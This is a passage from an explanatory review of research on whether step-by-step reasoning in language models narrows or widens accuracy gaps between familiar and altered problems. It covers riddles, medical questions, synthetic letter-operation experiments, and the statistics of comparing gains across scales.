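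The researchers told each model how much to reason, and ran Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 with no reasoning as well. Both models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. They typically began by naming the paradox, then applied the complicated solution that goes with it. On ordinary arithmetic tests such as GSM8K, models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer, so long reasoning isn't harmful in general. The paradox questions have no matched originals, so the experiment can't be used to measure a familiarity gap.

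OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added irrelevant mathematical puzzles to the question, although this would normally make it harder. The extra text probably hid the question's resemblance to the paradox, so o3 just dealt with the simple question at the end.

In a second test, the researchers did not set the reasoning length, and they ranked five answers to each question by how long the reasoning was. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 again did worse with longer reasoning, while o3 did about the same. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model may write more after its reasoning has already gone wrong.

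### When more reasoning helped

OpenAI's o4-mini did better on Jang and colleagues' altered maths problems when it reasoned more. Its accuracy rose from 19.1% at low reasoning effort to 22.8% at high effort on the AIME problems, and from 26.5% to 38.5% on the MATH500 problems. The AIME increase is small enough to be due to chance.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, made 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles and compared "thinking" with "non-thinking" models:

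| Company | Non-thinking model | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 29.5% | o3: 59.7% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 48.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 58.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 46.3% | Claude Sonnet 4: 54.4% |

The best models were almost perfect on the original puzzles, so the thinking models seem to have had smaller familiarity gaps. But each pair compares two different models, and the thinking model is either newer or larger, so the comparison can't show how much the reasoning itself helped. On Jang and colleagues' puzzles, by contrast, GPT-4o scored higher (48.4%) than the reasoning model o4-mini (29.5%).

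Even the three thinking models that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested got at least 40% of the altered puzzles wrong. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing one phrase in an elementary-school problem could lower the performance of even o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by 60%.

### Chains that notice the change and drop it

The written steps show how a model can go wrong after reading the question correctly. In a classic puzzle, pairs of rabbits produce new pairs, and the number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...). In Jang and colleagues' version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the number never changes. A model without reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as "trivial", took the rabbits to be "temporarily infertile" and applied the Fibonacci sequence.

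This seems to have happened often. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response contained a step similar to one in the correct solution. With reasoning on, 96.3% of Qwen3-32B's responses to the puzzles contained such a step, but only 37.2% of its answers were right. With reasoning off, 84.2% of responses contained one and 67.7% of answers were right. The check is lenient, since one similar step is enough and some correct solutions begin by restating the question. Still, the model seems to have mentioned the altered condition at least as often in long chains as in short ones, and then abandoned it more often.

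*ReverseMath* (2026) gives an example in which a maths problem was rewritten to ask for a different quantity, changing the answer from 20 to −1. The model correctly calculates 100 − 101 = −1, but then writes that "the number of feet cannot be negative" and gives 100 − |−1| = 20. That expression actually equals 99, so the 20 can't have come from the calculation, and the model had probably memorised it from the original problem. Models also gave the original answer more often on older test sets, which they are more likely to have seen in training.

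### Did the model suspect a typing error?

A model may answer the usual version because it assumes the person asking made a mistake, which can be a sensible guess. Suppose that for every person who asks an altered version of a famous riddle on purpose, 10,000 people try to ask the original, and one in 1,000 of those accidentally uses the altered wording. Ten of every eleven people who send the altered wording would then want the original answer. A model that gives that answer is still relying on what is common, but it may have understood the altered wording.

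Some models notice the changed detail but treat it as a mistake. One of Jang and colleagues' puzzles stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a famous puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and the model took this for a typo. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzles, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and start walking. They all go the same way, so they can't collide head-on. One model said it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and gave the usual answer, a 3/4 chance of a collision. The wording is so odd that a person might make the same correction.

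Even the altered cowboy riddle invites suspicion. It ends with "How is this possible?", which implies that something needs explaining, although nothing does.

Jang and colleagues tested this explanation by telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the instructions as given. The most effective of three versions of this hint raised accuracy from 29.6% to 42.7% on the altered AIME problems and from 30.6% to 40.5% on the altered MATH500 problems. Accuracy on the original problems rose by 3 points on AIME and stayed the same on MATH500. The familiarity gap shrank by about 10 points on each set, to 33 points on AIME and 45 on MATH500. Unless the model ignored the hint, suspected typing errors seem to explain some of the mistakes but not most of them. Faulty answer keys may account for some of the rest.

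Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested five small open models with a stricter prompt, instructing them not to use memorised solutions or assume a standard interpretation. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points, but the best model reached only 56.4%.

Another approach is to rewrite the whole problem, so that models are unlikely to mistake the change for a typing error. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) disguised famous probability puzzles, and accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. Most of the disguised puzzles kept the same mathematics, so the fall mainly shows that models had trouble applying a known solution to a new story. One puzzle also reversed the answer to the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant should switch doors, but models still tended to recommend switching.

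Researchers can also state a changed rule explicitly, as Wu and colleagues did with base-9 addition, or alter the question in a way that leaves it natural to ask.

### Medical questions that read naturally

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the evidence that distinguishes two similar diseases, so the correct diagnosis changes. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs on criteria that included whether both cases were medically plausible, and approved 96.1%. The second description reads like an ordinary patient with a different disease, so little about it suggests a typing error.

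The main measure is how often a model that diagnosed the first patient correctly then wrongly gave the second patient the same diagnosis. Even the strongest of the 17 models tested made this mistake often. GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptoms completely in more than 35% of its errors. When it did mention them, 43% of the errors came from too little analysis and 22% from reasoning that defended the wrong diagnosis. More reasoning might therefore correct some of these errors, but it could also help a model justify a bad first guess.

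Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made a simpler change in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 68 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". This is a normal exam option, so it shouldn't look like a mistake.

| Model | Original | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 83.8% | 8.8 points |
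| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.7% | 58.8% | 33.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.7% | 38.2 points |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. Jang and colleagues found the opposite when they switched reasoning on, but the comparison here is between different models. Every run of all six models used a prompt asking for a chain of thought.

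The altered questions may also be harder. A model can often answer the original by picking the option that fits best, but in the altered version it has to reject every specific option. If a question asks for the best next step in treatment, the second-best step may still look reasonable. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in all 68 questions, but no doctors took the altered test for comparison.

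*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 new questions in which a familiar clue points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient taking blood thinners is less alert than usual. This would normally suggest bleeding in the brain and call for a head scan, but the patient was born without a brain. The correct choice is to ask for more information.

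DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%, while five physicians averaged 66%. R1 and V3 share a base model, so training R1 to reason seems to have made little difference. Every model's prompt included worked chains of thought, so the scores don't compare reasoning with direct answers. The test also had no ordinary versions of the questions, so we can't calculate a familiarity gap.

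Newer reasoning models have caught up with the physicians on this test. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 75% for Claude 4.1 Opus and no significant difference between the physicians and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 Fast. Of the 20 questions that most physicians got wrong, Claude consistently answered 11 correctly.

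The newer models did better than models without reasoning, but Shidara and colleagues ran every reasoning model only at its highest effort, so the improvement could come from longer reasoning, better medical knowledge or other changes in training. Kim and colleagues also put the questions online, so some of the newer models may have seen them during training.

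## Small models whose training data are known

Outsiders who can't see a model's training text can't be sure that an altered riddle or exam question was new to the model. OLMo 2's training text is searchable, but researchers still have to estimate familiarity from word counts. Some researchers avoid this problem by generating all the data and training a small model on it from scratch. They know every example the model has seen, and they can test it on specific cases they kept out of training.

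These small models are a limited guide to the ones people use, because they learn from strings of letters or invented variables instead of ordinary language, and usually train on one task. A model trained only on four-letter strings may fail on five-letter ones because its training was narrow, not because of a limit of step-by-step reasoning. Successes also need careful interpretation, because researchers can design the data to suit the method.

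### Connecting things that never appear together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) used this approach to explain why steps help. They illustrated the idea with a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but a page about a country rarely describes its capital's climate. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can connect the two facts.

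The same idea works with probabilities. Suppose A is overnight snow, B is a late school bus and C is a pupil missing the first lesson. A model has often read about snow with late buses, and about late buses with missed lessons, but hardly ever about snow with missed lessons. It can still estimate how snow affects lessons by adding up the possibilities for the bus:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), summed over the values of B.

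In an invented example, the bus is late on 90% of snowy mornings, and a pupil misses the lesson 80% of the time when the bus is late and 10% of the time when it isn't. The probability that the pupil misses the lesson on a snowy morning is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If the bus is late on 30% of all mornings, the pupil misses 31% of lessons overall, and a model that couldn't connect snow to lessons might answer 0.31 instead.

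The sum assumes that once you know whether the bus was late, knowing whether it snowed doesn't help you predict whether the pupil misses the lesson. If the school also starts later on snowy days, a pupil on a late bus might miss the lesson only half the time on those days. The true figure would then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, but the sum would still give 0.73.

A single chain of thought follows only one possibility. If the model writes that the bus was late, it estimates 80%, and if it writes that the bus was on time, it estimates 10%. Only the average over many chains comes close to 73%. In Prystawski and colleagues' experiments, estimates based on one or two chains were worse than direct estimates, and step-by-step reasoning did better only when the researchers averaged more than three chains. Their main results average ten.

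They also proved that reasoning in steps helps in a simple case, where the variables form a line and the model sees only neighbors together. In the proof, the model learns each link as a mixture of the true probabilities and a uniform guess, and it guesses uniformly for variables it never saw together. If the true probabilities make up 90% of the mixture, a chain of two links keeps 81% of the true relationship and a chain of ten keeps 35%. Reasoning in steps is therefore always better than guessing directly in this setting, but its advantage shrinks as the chain gets longer.

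### Training data that made steps useful

Prystawski and colleagues generated ten networks, each with 100 yes-or-no variables and 100 random links between them. They trained a separate 33-million-parameter model on a million examples from each network. Each example listed the values of a few variables that were close together in the network. The researchers chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables in each network and never let both members of a pair appear in the same example. After training, each model had to estimate the probability of one member of a pair from the value of the other.

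Reasoning in steps made these estimates significantly more accurate. Accuracy was almost the same whether the researchers or the model chose the intermediate variables. Irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help, so the benefit came from the content of the steps and not from the extra text.

With two other kinds of training data, steps were of little use:

- When each example listed nearly all the variables, direct answers and answers with steps were about equally accurate.
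- When the variables in an example came from the same neighborhood of a different network, they usually had little influence on each other. The model learned no reliable links, so it had no reliable steps to write.

In the second case, the model's estimates stayed fairly close to how common each value was overall. This resembles large models' tendency to favor probable outputs, but it doesn't explain every error the small model made. When the model was trained on the right neighborhoods, its direct estimates for the separated pairs were much further from the overall rates but still less accurate than its estimates made with steps.

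For related pairs that did appear together in training, direct answers were already nearly perfect, with a typical error of about 6 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning could improve these answers very little, but it clearly improved answers for the separated pairs, so it must have narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar pairs. This is also a ceiling effect, but it is informative because the model didn't need to work out what it had already learned directly.

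Reasoning in steps also reduced the amount of training needed. A model that saw all the variables together, including the 25 pairs, needed about 650 million training tokens before its direct answers were as good as the other model's step-by-step answers were after about 200 million.

### Letter puzzles with one thing changed

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They built a setting called DataAlchemy, in which models learn two operations on strings of letters, here called R and M. R is rot-13, so APPL becomes NCCY. M moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each problem gives a string and the operations to apply. For APPL with R and then M, the model should write NCCY, note that M is still to come, and answer CCYN.

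The researchers trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch. They also fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, by training them further on the new task. The table shows how often the steps and the answer were both right. "n/a" marks results that they show only in graphs or don't report.

| Change between training and test | Trained from scratch | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
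|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | 0.01% | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One known and one unknown operation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only unknown operations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strings of 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters instead of 4 | 0% | n/a | n/a |
| One operation instead of two | n/a | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | n/a | 0% | 0.26% |
| Random changes to the input, 5% noise | n/a | 32.3% | 10.0% |
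| Random changes to the input, 30% noise | n/a | 1.1% | 0.2% |

The drop is large, but several of these zeros are weak evidence about reasoning. A model trained only on R has never seen what M does, and a person in the same position couldn't work it out either. The noise came from inserting, deleting or replacing tokens. Deleting a letter from a four-letter string leaves three letters, a length the models couldn't handle even without noise.

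The failures with length are more informative because they show that the models had learned the usual length of a reply along with the operations. Given the five letters IGLLQ, a model trained on four-letter strings answered with four letters. Given a single operation, a model trained on two operations wrote extra letters to fill out its steps. When the researchers grouped the training text so that its length varied, the models did better on new lengths.

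Zhao and colleagues found that a little extra training, with new cases at a share of only 0.015%, was generally enough for a model to handle an unseen combination or operation. They regard this as a patch that slightly widens what counts as familiar. But if that is a share of all four-letter strings, it amounts to about 69 examples, which can't contain the answers for the other 456,907 strings, so the model must have learned something it could apply to them. Extra training was less effective for unfamiliar strings. It helped when the new strings were close to the test strings, but did almost nothing when they differed by three edits.

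### The right operation at the wrong time

The most important result in the table is the 0.01% for new combinations, because the model had trained on both operations. In one test, it trained on R then R, R then M, and M then R, and had to solve M then M. It wrote the correct first step every time but almost never gave the correct answer.

This may be because R always came second in training when M came first, so the model could learn to follow M with R without using the second instruction. Zhao and colleagues give an example of this kind of mistake from a model trained only on R then M. Asked to apply R twice to HUSP, it correctly wrote UHFC after the first step, then wrote M in place of the second R and answered HFCU.

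The tiny success rate also fits this explanation. For a few strings, such as ANAN, R and M give the same result, so a model that always chose the wrong second operation would still get those strings right. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%. The model seems to have carried out both operations perfectly but chosen the wrong second operation nearly every time.

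Correct answers could be misleading too. A model trained to apply R and then M produced 100% correct answers but 0% correct steps when tested on M and then R. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the model could reach the right answer using the order it was trained on. When Zhao and colleagues replaced R with an operation that reverses the string, so that order did matter, accuracy after the same kind of swap was 0%.

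They support their view with a mathematical bound on how badly a model can do on new data:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × distance + a term for sampling error,

where B is the largest possible loss and the distance between the training and test data runs from 0 to 1. For a combination that never occurs in training, the distance is 1, so the bound allows a loss of at least 2B. Since the loss can't exceed B, the bound rules nothing out. Prystawski and colleagues' separated pairs were also completely absent from training, and steps worked well on them. How different the new data are overall therefore can't be what decides whether steps help.

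The experiments also didn't include models trained to answer directly. They show that written steps can fail on unfamiliar problems, but they can't show whether the steps widened or narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems.

### Do these models represent large ones?

One objection is that a tiny model trained on one puzzle may have little in common with a large language model. In a published reply, the blogger Sean Goedecke wrote that he did not think the paper was very good, and described its strategy as training a transformer of about 600,000 parameters.

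The current version of the paper answers part of this objection, since it includes models of up to 3 billion parameters and the two larger fine-tuned models. Size alone didn't solve the problem. But the larger models also had very narrow training on the task, with 24,000 rounds of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples counting repeats. Their failure at a one-step problem after so much practice with two-step problems may be a result of heavy fine-tuning rather than a limit they had before it. Zhao and colleagues report that the models answered at random before fine-tuning, which is unsurprising if nobody had told them what the operations meant.

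They conclude that the same principles extend to large language models in general. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that a model of any tested size can learn a rigid template if its training data never vary. Large models are trained on far more varied chains of reasoning, and o3-mini could decode common words in shift ciphers other than rot-13.

### A new whole or a new step

The two sets of results are consistent because they involve different kinds of unfamiliar problems. Reasoning in steps helped with Prystawski and colleagues' separated pairs because the model had learned each step, though it had never seen the whole sequence. It failed with an unknown operation because the model had never learned to do one of the required steps.

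The model knew M but had never gone from one M to another, so M then M contains an unfamiliar transition. Two operations in two positions allow only four combinations, and leaving one out of training always removes a transition too. DataAlchemy's two-step problems therefore can't test a new chain made only of familiar steps and transitions. Three-step problems could, using R, M, R as the new chain, because training on R, M, M and M, M, R would cover both of its transitions in the correct positions.

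In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) tested this idea more systematically by training small transformers on sequences of operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, and then testing them on new sequences. Models trained with written steps and models trained to answer directly both got worse as operations appeared in less familiar positions or next to less familiar neighbors. These models seem to learn each operation as tied to its place in the sequence.

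Pruthi and colleagues also found that direct answers could seem more accurate than they were, because many test sequences gave the same results as a training sequence, just as R then M gives the same result as M then R. When the researchers removed these duplicates, the accuracy of direct answers on new sequences fell to nearly zero.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, put the distinction into mathematics. Leaving out constants and sampling error, their result is

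error on the whole task ≤ Σ (error on step i in training + extra error on step i in the new task).

If every step is familiar, the extra error is zero, even if the chain as a whole is entirely new. Ten steps that each fail 1% of the time would then produce a wrong chain at most 10% of the time. If one step is unfamiliar, its extra error can be large enough to make the answer wrong. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' bound, this one distinguishes between the two cases.

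In Liang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on short chains could solve longer ones, while models trained without steps failed to learn how the parts fit together. The chain had to state the current result at each point, so that the model had everything it needed for the next step. Zhao and colleagues' models could not solve longer problems after training on short ones, perhaps because all their training problems had the same length. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) also reports a benefit from steps, finding that transformers learned to combine facts in new ways when their training data included chains of thought, whereas transformers in earlier studies without chains had struggled to do so.

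*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) shows that a small model can also learn, without writing out steps, to combine facts it has never seen combined. The model learned to do this after the researchers rearranged its training data, and its accuracy became perfect after long training.

The distinction is harder to apply to large models. In 7 × 26, each one-digit product is surely familiar. In base-9 addition, carrying is familiar but 5 + 8 = 14 is not, and a model has to get both right. Without the training data, researchers might call a step new just because the model got it wrong, and then no result could disprove the explanation. To test it, they would have to measure accuracy on the single steps separately and use it to predict accuracy on the whole problem.

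### Stored orderings and orderings in the prompt

A model may also be able to perform every step and still tend towards a remembered answer. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, studied this with questions about order. Most people know at once that windmills are larger than toasters. But if Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, comparing Leo with Zoe requires working through the statements. The researchers call the first strategy geometric, because the model stores the items in order, and the second algebraic, because the model reasons from the given statements.

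Ten small transformers were trained on many orderings, one of which made up 20% of the problems. They were then given prompts that reversed this common ordering. Without reasoning steps, the models agreed with the prompt less often than chance, except on adjacent items. With steps, they increasingly followed the prompt, and items further apart needed more steps. When the prompt agreed with the common ordering, direct answers were already almost perfect, so steps narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar orderings by raising accuracy on the unfamiliar one.

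Large language models behaved similarly. Russin and colleagues tested open models on real orderings, such as US states by population, and told them to use only the comparisons in the prompt. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were more accurate on the real order than on the reversed one in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. Allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy on the reversed order in 98 of the 110. That count may be somewhat too high, because the graphs show the best accuracy at any length up to the limit, which cannot fall as the limit rises.

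Jang and colleagues found the opposite with their altered puzzles, where longer reasoning often led models back to the famous answer. Step-by-step reasoning may overcome a remembered answer more easily in the ordering problems because they state every fact the model needs and can be solved by repeating one simple step. The instruction to ignore outside knowledge may also help, since it makes the reversed order harder to mistake for an error.

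Russin and colleagues also examined the models' internal workings, which gives unusually direct evidence of what the models relied on. In Qwen3-32B, they erased the part of the internal representation that encoded the real order of the states. The model got worse at answering from memory, but its accuracy after reasoning did not fall. When they instead disabled 32 of its 4,096 attention heads (components that draw information from other parts of the text), accuracy after reasoning fell and answers from memory barely changed. The model therefore seems to have relied much less on stored knowledge after reasoning.

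The two strategies may not always be so separate. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit sums, 5% of which had wrong answers that the models could only memorise. Even when a model gave a memorised wrong answer, its inner layers often contained the first digit of the correct one. It had apparently started to work out the sum and then replaced the result. These models wrote no steps, but the finding suggests that a model that gives a memorised answer may still have done some calculation.

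Training data influenced which strategy a model learned. Russin and colleagues varied how often each of 100 orderings appeared. When a few orderings dominated, the models became good at recalling them but poor at using new ones given in the prompt. When all were about equally common, the models became good at using new orderings but poor at recalling those from training. Over a wide range in between, they could do both. This may also help explain DataAlchemy's results, since using an instruction improves a model's predictions little in training if the data already make that instruction predictable.

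### Training on chains with wrong answers

If a chain works because its steps are familiar, the style of the chains used in training might matter as well as their correctness. To compare the two, *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned existing models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on three kinds of solution: correct solutions written by people, a larger model's solutions with correct final answers, and that larger model's solutions with wrong final answers.

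| Model and test | Human, correct | Model-written, correct answer | Model-written, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH500 | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Countdown | n/a | 36% | 16% |

On the school maths problems in GSM8K, the models learned much more from chains with wrong answers than from correct human solutions. Chandra and colleagues think this is because the model-written chains were closer to what the smaller models would write themselves. At the start of training, Gemma predicted these chains considerably better than the human solutions. When a model paraphrased the human solutions, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's score on MATH500 rose from 30% to 37%. However, a standard measure of the text's predictability barely changed, from 3.996 to 3.873, so paraphrasing may have helped in some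 other way too.

A chain with a wrong final answer can still be partly right. The researchers checked ten such chains from the larger Gemma model and found only minor problems in six, while four of ten chains with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. In Countdown, where a model has to combine given numbers to reach an exact target, chains with correct answers worked about twice as well as those with wrong answers.

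A further test kept the style similar but changed how much of the reasoning was sound. Chandra and colleagues had the larger model write completely flawed chains, with invented formulas and false claims. These were about as easy for Gemma 2B to predict as the good chains, but it scored 8% on MATH500 after training on them alone, compared with 23% after training on the chains with correct answers. A familiar style therefore made good steps easier to learn but didn't make up for bad ones. All the tests used ordinary problems, so they don't show whether a familiar style of reasoning helps more or less when the problem is unfamiliar.

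## How the choice of measure changes the answer

Two researchers can agree on every accuracy in an experiment and still disagree about whether step-by-step reasoning helped more on familiar inputs. For example, in the formula task that Li and colleagues gave to OLMo 2, reasoning in steps raised accuracy from 33.3% to 89.8% on familiar formulas and from 11.3% to 39.3% on rare ones. There are at least four reasonable ways to compare those gains.

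| Scale | Familiar formulas | Rare formulas | Steps helped more on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 56.5 | 28.0 | Familiar |
| Accuracy with steps divided by accuracy without | 2.7 | 3.5 | Rare |
| Share of errors removed | 85% | 32% | Familiar |
| Odds ratio | 17.6 | 5.1 | Familiar |

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. On familiar formulas, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 33.3% to 89.8%. That raised the odds from 0.5 to 8.8 (0.898 / 0.102), a factor of 17.6.

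Each scale suits a different question:

- Points show how many more formulas out of every 100 the model gets right. They suit someone deciding where to spend a fixed amount of reasoning.
- The ratio of accuracies suits someone who can check answers and throw away the wrong ones. On rare formulas, steps cut the number of answers needed for each right one from about 9 to 2.5. On familiar formulas, they cut it from 3 to 1.1.
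- The share of errors removed suits someone who can't check and wants to know how far apart the mistakes will be. With steps, OLMo made a mistake on about every tenth familiar formula, but still on more than half of the rare ones.
- The odds ratio suits questions about underlying ability, if you assume that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises.

Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, give a similar example with simulated data. A mentoring programme cuts the chance of quitting from 46.0% to 32.1% among staff who work on site, and from 4.5% to 1.1% among staff who work remotely. The reduction is larger on site in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger among remote staff as a share of the original risk (76% against 30%). They argue that the right scale depends on the decision the company has to make.

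*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if step-by-step reasoning and familiarity both affect accuracy, the effect of reasoning must differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs when measured as a difference, as a ratio, or both. A researcher who chooses between these measures after seeing the results can therefore nearly always find that reasoning favored one kind of input.

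### Floors and ceilings

Suppose that steps multiply the odds of a right answer by exactly 6 on every input, familiar or not. The change in the gap then depends only on where the scores start:

| | Familiar: direct | Familiar: steps | Unfamiliar: direct | Unfamiliar: steps | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 80% | 96% | 40% | 80% | −24 points |
| Hard task | 20% | 60% | 4% | 20% | +24 points |

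On the easy task, the familiar score reaches the ceiling, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 16. On the hard task, the unfamiliar score stays near the floor, so the gap grows from 16 points to 40. Step-by-step reasoning has the same underlying effect in both cases. These limits may explain part of the disagreement between experiments, since o1 was at the ceiling on ordinary sorting, while GPT-4 was at the floor on most ciphers when it answered directly.

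Psychologists know this problem well. *Discourse on measurement* illustrates it with two influences on memory. Their effects on the strength of a memory add up, but they can appear to interact when researchers measure the chance of recall. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* describes a real case involving the attentional blink, a brief lapse in noticing a second item just after spotting a first. Experiments disagreed about whether a harder first item makes the lapse worse. Scores converged near 100% in every experiment that found an effect and in none of the others.

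The other scales have their own distortions. A ratio of accuracies exaggerates changes near 0%, where going from 1% to 3% is a tripling, and it can't exceed 1.25 for a score that starts at 80%. The share of errors removed exaggerates changes near 100%, where going from 98% to 99% removes half the errors. The odds ratio treats both ends alike, but it becomes unstable near either one and is undefined at 0% or 100%. GPT-4 scored 100% on the normal SET game both with and without steps, so it has no odds ratio there. Similarly, the ratio in chess widened because the loss on the well-known positions was close to zero.

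Guessing gives 50% accuracy in yes-or-no tasks. One way to allow for this is to rescale each accuracy p as (p − 0.5) / 0.5, so that guessing scores zero. This doubles every difference. For GPT-4's judgments of chess openings, D rises from +10.4 points to +20.8. Figures from yes-or-no tasks therefore aren't directly comparable with those from tasks where guessing hardly ever works.

The best remedy is to choose tasks on which all four accuracies are well away from 0% and 100%. Otherwise, the odds ratio is a sensible default for comparing gains, as long as researchers also report the four accuracies so that readers can recalculate the gains on the other scales.

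### Results that hold on every scale

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) builds on a point the psychologist Geoff Loftus made in 1978. If a treatment helps two groups by different amounts, a different scale can make that difference disappear, but if it helps one group and harms the other, no scale that keeps the scores in the same order can do so.

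A change of scale could remove OLMo's formula result, because steps helped on both versions. In the counting task, steps raised accuracy slightly on familiar lists and lowered it slightly on rare ones, so they favored the familiar lists on all four scales. The capitalisation result also holds on every scale, but in the opposite direction. If the 4.8-point change in the counting gap isn't due to chance, it is therefore less open to dispute about scales than the 28.5-point change in the formula gap.

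### Sampling error

If the four accuracies come from independent sets of questions, the standard error of D is

SE(D) = √[F_s(1 − F_s)/n₁ + F_d(1 − F_d)/n₂ + U_s(1 − U_s)/n₃ + U_d(1 − U_d)/n₄],

where F and U are the accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, s and d stand for steps and direct answers, and each n is the number of questions behind that accuracy. With 200 lists in each cell, the standard error for counting would be 6.4 points. The 95% interval would run from about −8 to +17, and a D of 4.8 would mean very little.

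Li and colleagues had far more lists than that: 6,000 familiar and 17,500 rare. If they tested OLMo on all of them, the standard error is 1.0 point and the interval runs from 2.8 to 6.8 points. For the formulas, with 1,314 familiar and 3,942 rare, the standard error is 1.8 points.

The formula treats all the answers as independent, which is often wrong, and the error can go either way. It is too cautious when the model answers the same questions with and without steps. A list that is hard one way is usually hard the other way too, so part of the luck in drawing the questions cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, whose variance is

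Var(s − d) = Var(s) + Var(d) − 2Cov(s, d).

If the correlation between OLMo's answers with and without steps were 0.5, the standard error for counting would fall from 1.0 point to 0.7. With 200 lists per cell, the same correlation would lower it from 6.4 points to 4.5.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how large a difference between two models must be to be significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. At about 50% accuracy, the models must differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison, but by only 8 points in a paired one, which compares their results problem by problem. Also averaging many answers to each problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points, because scores often vary more across a model's answers to the same question than across questions.

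Li and colleagues had OLMo pick the most probable token every time, so it gave only one answer to each question. This removes the randomness, but Miller advises against doing it just to reduce noise. A model with a 60% chance of solving a problem would then either always solve it or always fail, so the randomness may only turn into larger differences between questions, which averaging several answers to each question can't remove.

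The formula understates the standard error when questions come in related groups. In one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. OLMo's rare formulas come in three versions of each original. Even if the three versions always succeeded or failed together, the standard error of D would rise only from 1.8 points to 2.2, which is still small compared with 28.5. The counting result is less secure because the lists reuse the same fruit names. If that tripled the standard error, the interval would run from about −1 to +11 and include zero.

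Published error bars may often be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors in language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such statistics, when a model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

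### Testing the change in the gap

The usual test for a difference between two gains is an interaction term in a logistic regression. Let U be 1 for an unfamiliar input and 0 for a familiar one, and let S be 1 with steps and 0 without. If p is the chance of a right answer to question i, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁U + b₂S + b₃(U × S) + qᵢ.

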